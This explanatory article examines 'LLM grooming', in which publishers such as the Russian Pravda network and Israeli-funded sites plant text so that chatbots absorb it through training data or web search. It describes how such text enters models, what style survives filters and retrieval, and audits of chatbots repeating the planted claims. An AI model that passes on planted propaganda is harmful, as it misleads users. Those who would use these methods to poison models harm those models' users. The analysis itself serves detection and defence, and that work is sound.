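# LLM grooming: planting agenda-driven text where language models learn

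## What LLM grooming is and how text reaches a language model

LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of text in the hope that large language models (LLMs) will repeat its claims or outlook to people who have never seen the original pages. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The publisher has an agenda, usually a political one, and the pages exist mainly for the programs that collect text from the web rather than for human readers. The term also covers attempts that fail to influence any model.

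The term "LLM grooming" comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, a report that the American Sunlight Project (ASP), a US nonprofit, published on 26 February 2025. EU DisinfoLab, a European research group, names Sophia Freuden as its primary author. ASP had been studying the Pravda network, a group of automated websites that copy pro-Kremlin news, and judged that the network's most likely audience was other software. ASP said only that the network "may be engaged in LLM grooming", and offered two other explanations that could be true at the same time. It called the technique similar to data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves, but "much more covert". It also compared the technique to search engine optimisation, which means getting a page to rank higher in search results. ASP distinguished grooming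 by its "malign intent" to have AI software reproduce a particular narrative or worldview.

The term caught on quickly. Eight days later, Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) covered a chatbot test that built on ASP's warning, conducted by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. MLex's *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies* reported that an EU official has since urged AI companies to cooperate in detecting the practice.

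### How a model learns from crawled text

A language model starts out as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that produce nonsense. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", with a blank to fill. The training software compares the model's guess with the word that really followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable next time. Training lowers the average error over all these predictions. The error for one word is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so it is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

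That calculation doesn't check whether text is true, so the training software treats a false sentence that appears on ten thousand pages as a pattern like any other. Groomers rely on this. But the model's prediction also depends on the words before the blank, so the same model can continue a sentence one way in the style of a partisan blog and another way in the style of an encyclopedia. A planted claim can therefore change the model's weights without appearing in its answers to ordinary questions.

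Models can reproduce some passages of their training text almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. OpenAI therefore oversimplifies a little when it stresses that the weights hold patterns and no copies of the text. On the same page, it mentions removing duplicate content to reduce the risk of repeating training data.

Much of the text comes from the web. Some developers run their own crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save copies of them, and many also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the corpus for one model, Claude Opus 5, holds more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Its sources include Common Crawl and pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected from March 2024 to July 2026. The corpus also includes licensed datasets, users'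 chats, machine-written text and printed matter, but a groomer can't easily plant text in most of those.

Even a very busy propaganda operation is small next to such a corpus. ASP estimated that the Pravda network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. At 500 tokens per article, that is 1.8 billion tokens a year, or less than 0.02% of ten trillion. The planted text may still be a far larger share of everything written on a narrow subject, so total volume alone proves little about its effect on a model.

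Developers also clean the text they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a 2026 paper on such attacks, lists the usual stages: extracting the text from the page, identifying its language, removing duplicates, and filtering for quality. In early 2025 ASP noted that outsiders did not know whether developers would screen out the kind of duplicates the Pravda network produces. Anthropic lists deduplication among its cleaning methods in the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI reports filtering out spam as well. These disclosures do not show how well such filters catch one article machine-translated into many languages.

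Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which post-training then turns into an assistant that answers questions. OpenAI describes this second stage as aligning the model with human values and preferences and making it useful and safe. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or score the answers it produces, and adjust the weights accordingly. They control this material far more tightly than they control web-crawl data. Post-training changes which learned patterns come out in a conversation, including how readily the chatbot disputes a false premise, but it does not erase what the model learned in pretraining. The same planted text can therefore show up in a model fresh from pretraining and be hard to find in the finished chatbot.

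### How a chatbot uses the live web

A finished model's weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, so chatbots search the web to answer questions about recent events. Increasingly, they search for other questions too. The chatbot sends a query to an index of pages that a crawler has already visited, and gets back a ranked list. Software then fetches some of those pages and places their text in the prompt, next to the user's question. The model writes its answer from that combined text, often with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The pages don't change the model's weights, and a user who asks the same question an hour later sets off a new search.

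OpenAI and Anthropic run different robots for these different jobs:

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collect text that may go into training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Build and improve the search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetch a page because a user asked something | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit. A newspaper, for example, can refuse the training crawler and admit the search crawler. These controls don't stop groomers, because they only exclude sites whose owners opt out. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search, so one visit to a planted page can be enough to make it available for both.

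### Two routes into an answer

Planted text can enter a model's weights during training (the training route), or a chatbot can find it in a web search while answering a question and use it in the answer (the retrieval route).

Retrieval is fast. OpenAI tells site owners that its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt, which gives a sense of the pace, although the figure doesn't cover new pages. Training is slower and much less regular. Anthropic's crawler had been collecting pages since March 2024 when the company released Claude Opus 5 on 23 July 2026, so a page in the corpus may have been collected a few weeks or more than two years before the release.

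The routes also differ in how long planted text keeps working. A page that reaches answers through search stops doing so when it goes offline or drops in the rankings. Once the text has shaped a model's weights, taking the page down does not change that model. Similarly, Anthropic tells site owners that blocking its training crawler signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of training sets. OpenAI trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so a planted claim does not carry over automatically. It can return if the page survives in an archive that the developer uses again. It could also return through training text written by an older model that had absorbed the claim. ASP worried about a similar loop, in which tainted models produce tainted content for other systems.

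To counter planted text, a search provider can drop a domain from its results for all users at once. In training, such text is easiest to filter out before the run. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes blacklists of disinformation domains and an extra topic filter for Russian-language pages. After the run, the developer can't delete a single article from the model's weights and has to retrain the model or use post-training to teach the chatbot better answers.

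Much reporting does not distinguish between the two routes, training and retrieval. NewsGuard's audit, whose text the AI Incident Database reposts, tested ten chatbots with a sample of 15 false narratives from the Pravda network. Gizmodo reported that the network's articles were "now incorporated" into the ten largest models, then explained the tactic in terms of retrieval. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* described the content as entering the chatbots' training data and cited the same audit as support.

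An audit of a chatbot's answers cannot show that a text was in its training data. Seven of the ten chatbots cited particular Pravda articles, which points to live search more than to the weights, since a chatbot without search can only produce a web address from memory and often makes one up. A developer who reads coverage that blames training data, and cleans only the training set, leaves the articles in the search index.

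### Data poisoning, backdoors and ordinary bias

ASP says only that grooming is "similar to data poisoning", but *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, classes it as a form of data poisoning. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) largely treats "grooming" and "AI poisoning" as synonyms too. Danet (2025) argues in *LLM Grooming* that classical poisoning corrupts a dataset that a developer has curated, whereas grooming floods the public sources from which such datasets come.

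The disagreement is mostly about how broadly to define data poisoning. If it covers any tampering with training data that aims to change a model's behaviour, then it includes grooming by the training route, though this is an unusual case because the groomer never touches the dataset. The groomer only publishes text, which the developer's crawler then collects. ASP probably found the technique covert in this sense, since the pages are open to anyone. The groomer may not even need a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* studies text that outsiders inject into ordinary sites. Grooming by the retrieval route is not data poisoning under this definition, because no training data changes.

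A backdoor is a narrower kind of planted behaviour, which appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. Grooming doesn't use a trigger, because it targets people who ask questions in their own words, such as who started a war. This makes grooming harder in one respect, because the planted text has to compete with everything else in the corpus about that war, whereas a rare trigger phrase appears in little other text. It also makes successful grooming easier to detect, because an auditor only has to ask the question. For both reasons, applying a result about backdoors to grooming requires further argument.

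Intent separates grooming from the bias that any large body of text contains. *TildeOpen LLM* explains that most Russian-language web content originates under Russian law, which suppresses alternatives to the state's view on certain subjects. A crawl of those pages will favour the state's view, and a model trained on them may do the same. But a Moscow newspaper that wrote for its subscribers in 2015 was not grooming language models. The distinction is hard to apply because the same article can fall on either side of it. A story that the state news agency TASS publishes for its readers is state media, but the same text may be grooming when the Pravda network copies it onto dozens of sites with hardly any visitors.

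### What different writers mean by the term

ASP emphasized the training data of language models, which its press release described as being flooded with content, although its report also mentioned search engine crawlers. *TildeOpen LLM* uses the term only for flooding training data. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also counts false claims planted in the hope that a chatbot's search engine will index them, and Danet and UTS likewise include retrieval. EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project against Russian disinformation, writes of both "training" models to reproduce falsehoods and injecting disinformation into their responses, but doesn't specify the route.

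Definitions of LLM grooming conflict over data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, uses "LLM grooming" for attempts to influence chatbots by targeting these voids. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* treats the void as a rival explanation, so if a chatbot cites a Pravda page because nothing better exists on the subject, the paper counts this as evidence against grooming. Under the institute's definition, the same citation can support a claim of grooming.

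The wide sense, which covers both training and search, better fits how these systems work. A publisher of planted text does not have to choose between the two routes, and often cannot know which, if either, picked up a page.

### Attempt, entry and effect

Is somebody trying? Does the text get in? Do answers change? Evidence on one of these questions often passes for evidence on another.

Evidence that a publisher is trying to groom language models comes from how its sites work, who their audience is, how much traffic the publisher seeks, and what the people behind the sites have said or written. A chatbot's answers are poor evidence of that intent, because a chatbot can repeat a claim that nobody planted for it.

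It is fairly easy to observe planted text reaching a chatbot through retrieval, because chatbots often list their sources. To find it in training data, a researcher has to look inside a corpus. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found Pravda content in Common Crawl, an archive that developers use, though each developer's own filters may still remove those pages before training. Corpora that companies keep private are harder to check. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions technical documentation, reference sites and mathematics sites among the crawled material, but it names no individual sites, so an outsider cannot use it to find out whether a given page was included.

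Measuring the effect of planted text requires comparing a model's answers with and without it. Researchers can do this with models they train themselves, but seldom with a commercial chatbot. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a false answer came from a planted page, an honest news report that quoted the claim, or a fabrication by the model.

The three questions can have different answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* collected 416 chatbot responses, found that 5% repeated disinformation, and concluded that there was little evidence for grooming. This result is small but useful evidence about the effect on chatbots. It has almost no bearing on whether the Pravda network is trying to influence them, since an attempt can fail. UTS combines these two questions when it asks whether Russia is "really successfully grooming AI" or whether the public is in a moral panic. Whether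 Russia is trying and whether it is succeeding may well have opposite answers.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. Most of those sources were overt Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network made up 1% of the hostile citations. The rate did not rise as the election approached. The researchers attributed the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants select sources, and considered coordinated interference a less likely cause.

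## How the content is produced, and why researchers think it is meant for machines

Most of what researchers know about attempted grooming comes from one case, the Pravda network. They infer its purpose from how the sites work, how much they publish and how few people read them. Each of these facts could have another explanation, and part of the wider operation is older than the chatbots it supposedly targets.

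### From local news portals to a global network

In autumn 2023 VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, was examining a website called pravda-fr.com. Its analysts found 192 related sites through shared icons, shared page code and neighbouring server addresses. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat*, published on 12 February 2024, sorts the 193 sites into three groups. The oldest group has 147 sites named after Russian and Ukrainian places, the first registered in 2013. Another 41, created between April and December 2022, are aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine. The last five appeared in June 2023 and publish in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. Their web addresses contain "pravda", the Russian word for truth. These five grew into what researchers now call the Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper of that name.

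The older portals carried mostly local news about sport, festivals and official events. According to VIGINUM, the operators turned to the war the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and later to Western countries that supported Kyiv.

In a second instalment, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, has built news portals since at least 2013, often in automated bursts. He registered 25 of them on 2 December 2013, less than three minutes apart. VIGINUM suggested that TigerWeb may be a contractor for an operator the agency could not identify.

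The network kept growing after it was exposed. A few weeks after the French report, the European Digital Media Observatory confirmed in *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) that it had expanded significantly inside the European Union. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, describes how the operators moved most sites under a single domain, news-pravda.com, in autumn 2024. They also began adding subdomains, which are prefixes that a domain's owner can create at almost no cost. A site for the United States appeared on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. Sites named after Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron, NATO and the EU followed on 8 November. Another 28 subdomains opened between 3 December and 8 January, and the new sites included versions in Welsh, Basque and Catalan.

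By February 2025, ASP had counted 182 domains and subdomains. Many are old addresses that redirect to newer ones, so ASP put the number of distinct sites at 97. Other totals differ partly because they include different sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts 150 sites, but about 40 of those are Ukrainian city portals that ASP leaves out. *Pravda Network*, from the Georgian fact-checkers at Myth Detector, puts the current total at more than 200 websites. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network*, a public dashboard, tracks each site's output and sources as new articles appear.

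### How an article gets onto a site

The operators publish only text that their software copies from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and the websites of official bodies. CEDMO, a Central European research group on digital media, analysed more than 4.3 million of the network's articles from over 8,000 sources and found that Telegram supplied up to 75% of the material. Some of the channels are obscure, including one with 474 subscribers that was among the French site's main sources.

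The software then machine-translates the text, and apparently nobody checks the result. VIGINUM found that the French version of a TASS story about Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, calls her "the Column". On the Taiwanese site, ASP found the BRICS group of countries spelled "BRIKS", the Russian abbreviation in Latin letters.

Finally, the article goes out on one or more sites. DFRLab found that the old local portals and the newer Pravda sites fetch their articles through an identical internal interface, so the same software can supply any number of sites. ASP found the same English text on the sites for North Korea and Syria. It also noticed that most of the non-English sites had added an English option, which gives each one another set of English pages.

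The limited editorial work goes into choosing sources for each target. In *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election*, an investigation for the broadcaster ABC, Lavoipierre and Workman (2025) found that roughly a quarter of Pravda Australia's articles reproduced posts by Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer living in the Russian consulate in Sydney. Boikov told them he had not known about it. Other sites are less tailored, and ASP found nothing specific to Basque communities on the Basque site.

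Much of the output is ordinary news. Of 100 articles that ASP sampled from the US site on 30 January 2025, 20 were about the previous day's air accident in Washington. NewsGuard has identified 207 provably false claims across the network, which is a small number beside millions of articles, even though many articles can repeat one claim. The network might therefore plant its general slant in a model as well as specific falsehoods.

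### Checking the volume estimate

The figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from a sample of ten sites. ASP drew the ten at random from its list of 97 and counted the articles each published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025. The counts ranged from 3 on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. The total was 2,134, a mean of 213.4 per site. ASP multiplied the mean by the number of sites, reported 20,273 articles per 48 hours, and converted this to more than 3.6 million a year.

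ASP's total of 20,273 contains a small multiplication error, since 213.4 times 97 is about 20,700. ASP's figure matches 95 sites instead. This 2% difference matters less than the uneven sample. The Serbian site alone supplied 52% of the articles, while four of the ten sites published fewer than 20 each. As a result, the standard error of the total, which measures how much it could vary through chance in sampling, is about 10,000 articles per 48 hours, or half the estimate.

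The draw also missed some of the busiest sites. ASP counted 3,474 articles in 48 hours on the US site, more than on all ten sampled sites together, and concluded that its total was "highly likely" too low. Simple variations on the calculation give a sense of the range:

| Calculation | Articles per 48 hours | Articles per year |
|---|---|---|
| ASP's published figure (213.4 × 95) | 20,273 | 3.7 million |
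| The stated number of sites (213.4 × 97) | 20,700 | 3.8 million |
| Serbian site counted once, the other 96 at the mean of the remaining nine | 12,013 | 2.2 million |
| US site counted once, the other 96 at ASP's mean | 23,960 | 4.4 million |

The lowest of these figures seems too low, given other counts. Sensika's *The Data Behind the Russian “Pravda” Disinformation Network* examines 643,601 articles about or for 45 countries from December 2024 to March 2025. That is roughly 7,150 a day, or 2.6 million a year, from only part of the network. In 2023, VIGINUM counted 152,464 articles on the five original sites in under three months, about 1,700 a day.

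*Hundreds of English-language websites link to pro-Kremlin propaganda*, a news report on research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes a surge in output during 2025 to as many as 23,000 articles a day. ASP's estimate of 3.6 million articles a year averages about 10,000 a day. Because the ISD figure is a peak, the comparison does not show that output doubled, but it does suggest that 3.6 million is too low for 2025 as a whole.

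NewsGuard's figure of 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024 is probably too high. NewsGuard credits the number to ASP, but ASP had measured a rate in early 2025 and projected it over twelve months. Dozens of the sites counted in that rate did not exist until the last weeks of 2024.

### The case for a machine audience

ASP argued that the sites are too poorly built, and too little read, to be meant for people. They have no search function, photographs and videos overlap or are misplaced, and scrolling down a homepage often loads little or no new content. The website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has clear layouts, menus and a working search box, so Russian propagandists evidently know how to build a site for readers.

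The audience is also small. ASP, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, reported 955 visits to the US site in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' homepages, half had eight subscribers or fewer, and only eight channels had more than 30. The 12 X accounts still working had between 18 and 57 followers each, and all followed one another. Pravda Australia published up to 155 stories a day before the country's 2025 election, but a spokesperson for the Australian Electoral Commission told ABC that it had fewer than ten Telegram subscribers.

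A publisher that produces thousands of pages a day for almost no human readers may be writing for machines. ASP suggested two possible audiences, the crawlers that feed search engines and the programs that collect training text. It also pointed to VIGINUM's finding that the sites were optimised for search. The site pravda-fr.com was not among the first results for "France Ukraine", but on 20 October 2023 it was Google's top result for "leader palestine syndicate". Few pages match such narrow queries, so a little-known site can rank first. TigerWeb sells search optimisation and claims on its website to lift clients' pages to the top of Google and Yandex.

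An observation is stronger evidence that the content is meant for machines if it would be surprising had the operators some other purpose. Broken pages are weak evidence, because an operation that copies, translates and publishes without human checks will produce bad pages whoever they are for. Some faults can also hinder machines. Crawlers find articles by following links, and a homepage that fails to load its older items can hide links from them too. Some changes to the sites make more sense for people. DFRLab reports that dnr-news.ru, an older portal in the same family, came back in 2022 with a modern, user-friendly design, and in 2024 gained named editors and contact details. The new English option also helps human visitors, although it gives crawlers more pages to collect.

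The low traffic is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 955 visits were to a site less than two months old. The five older sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, from 10,700 for the French one to 55,000 for the Spanish one, so they did have readers, though few for sites aimed at whole countries. NewsGuard gives the same figure of 955 for pravda-en.com, which had 36,700 visits in VIGINUM's count, so one of the two attributions is probably wrong. X had also suspended or otherwise disabled 29 of the network's accounts, which limited its following there.

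McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told ABC that the operators had "invested zero resources" in building a human audience on social media. But they had opened accounts on Telegram, VK, X and Bluesky, which would be of little use if only crawlers mattered. From October 2023, VIGINUM also saw 304 automated X accounts share links to the French, English and German sites. Those accounts belonged to a separate Russian campaign, RRN or Doppelgänger, so someone in that campaign thought the articles were worth showing to people. Low readership is weak evidence that the sites were never meant for people, since a site that tried and failed to attract readers would look much the same from outside.

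Search optimisation shows that the operators wanted software to find their pages, but the intended readers may have been people using search engines. In 2024, VIGINUM described the optimisation as a way to reach a wide audience, without mentioning chatbots. It would also have served that purpose in 2013, when Shevchenko was already building portals.

That history also weakens ASP's argument from timing. ASP dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. One of the five Pravda addresses dates from that month, but its site published nothing until June, and the operators had been running automated news portals for about ten years by then. The invasion of Ukraine explains their change of direction in 2022 better than ChatGPT, which did not yet exist.

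The amount of repeated text is the strongest hint that the content is meant for machines. Human readers gain little from dozens of copies of one article, whereas ASP reasons that a larger set of pages is more likely to end up in a model. However, exact copies are the easiest text for a developer to remove before training, and an operator who had studied how companies prepare their data would presumably vary the wording more than this one does. Translation into many languages adds some of that variation, perhaps by accident.

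### John Mark Dougan's remarks

The closest to an admission that the content is meant for machines comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow in 2016 and produces pro-Kremlin disinformation there. According to NewsGuard, he told a Moscow roundtable on 27 January 2025 that by promoting Russia's version of events "we can actually change worldwide AI". He called AI "a tool to be leveraged" and said that more diverse sources would have more effect on "future AI". Russian media posted the recording on YouTube.

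This shows that at least one propagandist working for Russia's side was publicly recommending the idea. ABC went further and reported that Dougan had "confirmed" the theory about the Pravda network's purpose. He could confirm it only if he knew what the network's operators intended, and his published remarks do not mention the network.

Dougan has his own operation. Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* (2025) links him to CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, which launched more than 200 fake news websites in 2025. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, tracks CopyCop as a network with its own infrastructure and target languages. CopyCop uses language models to generate stories for sites that pose as independent outlets, while the Pravda sites copy existing text.

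Dougan's connection to the network is through its content. ASP notes that the wider Portal Kombat network has amplified CopyCop material, and NewsGuard found Dougan's fabricated stories about Volodymyr Zelensky on Pravda sites. A network that automatically copies pro-Kremlin sources would pick up such stories whether or not anyone had spoken to Dougan. This does not show that he runs the network, advises it or has inside knowledge of it.

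Dougan's best-known boast, that he had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", was about his own websites, as ABC's wording makes clear. It may be a garbled version of a NewsGuard finding. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated false stories from his sites in about a third of their responses. The test questions were chosen because they concerned those stories, so the result does not show what share of the world's AI he had infected.

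Dougan's remarks are also ambiguous about method. He complained that existing models "have all been trained using Western media sources" and said that "we need to start training AI models without this bias". This could mean planting text for Western companies to collect or, equally, that Russia should train its own models, a policy Vladimir Putin had announced in November 2023.

### Other explanations for the same sites

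Besides grooming, ASP considered mass saturation, which means publishing so much material that people come across it wherever they look, including on other websites that quote it. It also considered the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times. ASP thought this effect could be especially strong when the repetitions seem to come from separate sources.

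There is good evidence for saturation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counts 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. ISD's *Link by link* identifies 919 outside websites that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. In more than 80% of the citations ISD analysed, the linking site treated the network as credible. ISD attributed this reach to the volume of publishing, which puts the articles in front of writers looking for sources on subjects that matter to Russia. Visitor counts for the Pravda sites don't include people who read only those other pages.

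The illusory truth explanation also requires the same person to see the same claim repeatedly, and the link counts do not show how often this happens. It is unlikely to happen on the Pravda sites themselves, where traffic is low and visits last about half a minute. But someone might see a claim on Telegram, then on a blog, and then in a Wikipedia article that cites the network. Saturation could plausibly produce the illusory truth effect in this way, but there is little to suggest that the operators planned it.

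Some simpler motives don't involve AI or psychology. DFRLab describes the reposting as partly a way around sanctions on Russian outlets, because a story from a sanctioned broadcaster can still reach European readers through an unfamiliar web address. Money may also have played a part in the older portals. DFRLab found that TigerWeb's website and fourteen news sites used the same Google AdSense code, which identifies the account that receives advertising income. The news sites could earn that income only if people visited them.

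The launch dates suggest that elections mattered as well. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* shows a coordinated wave of new domains in April 2024, two months before the European Parliament elections. Text published then could reach voters directly or through search, but a new model could hardly have been trained on it and released in time. If the operators had these elections in mind, they did not expect to influence them through model training.

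The network may also be padding its output to satisfy whoever pays for it. If TigerWeb is a contractor, as VIGINUM suspects, a long list of countries and a large article count would impress a client. ASP's sample fits this explanation quite well. Three articles in two days on the Guinea-Bissau site, or five on the Cameroon site, are too few to flood a search engine or a training set, but they do add another country to the list. This is still a guess, because none of these investigations includes a contract or a payment record, and NewsGuard calls the network "well-funded" without giving a budget.

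On this evidence, the network looks most like a republishing system that its operators built to make pro-Kremlin text easy to find and kept extending because each extension cost little. They may have planned to influence AI in 2023, or they may have adopted that aim later. By spring 2025, newspapers in several countries were reporting that the network was changing chatbots' answers, which would have given the operators the idea if they did not already have it.

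### What would prove intent

Later accounts have tended to be less cautious than ASP's report. In December 2025 ASP's chief executive told a committee of the British parliament that the network was publishing "in order to" groom language models (Jankowicz, in *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*). NewsGuard announced that it had "confirmed" the strategy, based on an audit in which chatbots cited the network's pages. The audit does not establish the operators' intent, because chatbots would cite those pages just as readily if the operators had only been targeting Google.

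Direct proof would have to come from the people involved. It could be a contract or budget that named chatbots or training data as a target, internal messages, or testimony from someone at TigerWeb or its client. If the operators had tested chatbots with their own claims and then changed what they published in response, that would also be strong evidence.

Even without a leak, researchers could look for technical evidence that a site's content is meant for machines. They could request the same page as an ordinary browser and as an AI company's crawler, such as GPTBot, and compare the text the site returns. A version prepared specially for the crawler would be hard to explain in any other way. Allowing GPTBot to visit would mean little, since any site that doesn't block it does the same. The presence of Pravda pages in Common Crawl is also weak evidence of intent, because that archive collects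 pages from all kinds of publishers.

Two other sources are relevant to the question but do not answer it. An article in the Odessa Journal reports that Russian specialists have studied how ranking and data-collection algorithms work. This would be important if true, but the article attributes it to unnamed investigators and cites no document. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, has firmer evidence that people in and around Russian influence networks discuss AI, share techniques and recruit staff with technical skills, but it does not assess what senior intelligence officials are planning.

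## How it differs from misinformation written for people, and from marketing

A contract for a campaign that the Israeli government pays for in the United States names chatbots as a target, while no such contract has surfaced for the Pravda network. Clock Tower X, a consultancy run by Donald Trump's 2020 re-election campaign manager, Brad Parscale, took on the work in August 2025. The contract, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, commits the firm to websites that deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations" (GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT). Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using the sites to influence search engines and chatbots.

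His staff have built at least 11 sites, including Paxpoint (on peace efforts), Fact Signal (on fact-checking) and Justorium (on law). Most of them average a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The operator has stated that the sites are meant for machines, whereas researchers had to infer this about the Pravda network from similar traffic figures.

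OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that appears to have targeted people. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely based in Russia, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI judged the operation by views and followers, and did not suggest that its operators were trying to influence AI models.

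### Writing for readers and writing for models

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the writer knows they are false. Disinformation is the deliberate kind. Grooming can use either, or neither, since a model can also pick up a slant from true statements. The two routes into an answer differ enough to need separate columns:

| | Misinformation written for people | Text planted for chatbots' web searches | Text planted for training |
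|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Readers, viewers, followers | Software that picks pages for an answer | Crawlers, data filters, the training run |
| Success | People believe the claim and pass it on | A chatbot uses the page in an answer | A new model repeats the claim or outlook |
| Style | Emotional, surprising, easy to share | Factual tone, statistics, a close match to a likely question | Ordinary enough to pass quality filters |
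| Purpose of repetition | Familiarity, an impression of wide agreement | More pages to match more questions | More examples of one pattern, if they survive deduplication |
| Delay | Minutes to days | Hours to weeks | Months to years |
| Feedback | Views, shares, comments | The operator asks the chatbot and checks its links | Very little, and hard to trace to any page |
| Detection | Fake accounts, coordinated posting | Links in answers, audits | Searches of training sets, comparisons between models |

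Researchers can grade a campaign aimed at people by how far it spreads. OpenAI placed the Burke operation at the lower end of category three on the six-level Breakout Scale, meaning it had appeared on several platforms and may have reached some real audiences. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A scale like this would not detect grooming, because a page that nobody visits still succeeds if a chatbot uses it.

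The difference in style shows on the Burke site, where a report on France complains that the country "was opened like a safe with historical capital", a line meant to make readers angry. By contrast, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale's team built a simulated AI platform and tested whether it drew on their pages. The platform was most likely to pick up information that was well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organised.

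The sites don't always follow that pattern. A Paxpoint page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed with the US Justice Department in January is an opinion column that lists conditions for peace in Gaza and adds, "These are not extreme demands." A page from another site, Allyvia, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February, is closer to a policy brief. It presents a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel as consistent with Trump's record on international institutions.

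The Hanover Institute for Public Policy keeps much more strictly to the factual style. It looks like an American think tank, but the New York media company Piro runs it for Israel's government advertising agency. The institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) has key findings, a chart, a section on limitations and frequently asked questions. It includes a sensible warning not to confuse what a chatbot can be tricked into producing with how it normally behaves.

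The report is slanted by what it selects. Its main source is a study by Saeed and colleagues with the subtitle "Arab-Centric Red Teaming of Frontier LLMs" (red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave). Hanover takes the study's figures on antisemitism and its average across eight kinds of bias, but the report mentions Arabs only in that subtitle, in the source list. A fact-checker looking for false sentences could check the whole page and miss this.

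The opening paragraph also garbles its main statistic. It gives a success rate of 0% to 76% depending on the model, "averaging 75.7%" across the eight categories. The range covers only attempts to draw out antisemitic content, while the 75.7% average covers all eight categories. The six antisemitism rates on the page average about 51%. A chatbot that used only the opening paragraph could easily pass on the wrong impression.

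Repetition also works differently. A propagandist who writes for people wants the same person to see a claim several times. The Hanover report gives one figure, a model's 56% refusal rate for prompts about Jewish people, seven times on a single page. A human reader would find that tedious, but search software often passes a chatbot only a few passages from a page, and repeating the figure puts it in answers to several differently worded questions. That may be why the page repeats it, although machine-written text is often repetitive anyway.

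Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) counted at least 100 Hanover articles in little more than a week. The Pravda network publishes more than that in an average hour. Many of the Hanover articles begin with a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "What Caused the Displacement of Palestinians in 1948?" At 4,000 tokens each, 100 articles would make up 0.000004% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. They would probably have little effect in training, but a single page can be enough to influence a chatbot's answer when it searches for a narrow question.

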